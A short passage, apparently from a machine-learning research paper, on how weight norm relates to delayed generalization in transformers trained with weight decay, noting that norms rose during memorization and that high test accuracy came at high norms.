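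The norm may still have contributed. Matching it to that of the normal runs added about 3,200 steps to the delay from mixing alone, although the two groups differed in size and the average excludes the two networks that failed. The normal runs also fit poorly with the theorem that the norm must fall. These transformers used weight decay, but their norm rose during memorization and then levelled off, and they reached high test accuracy at high norms.
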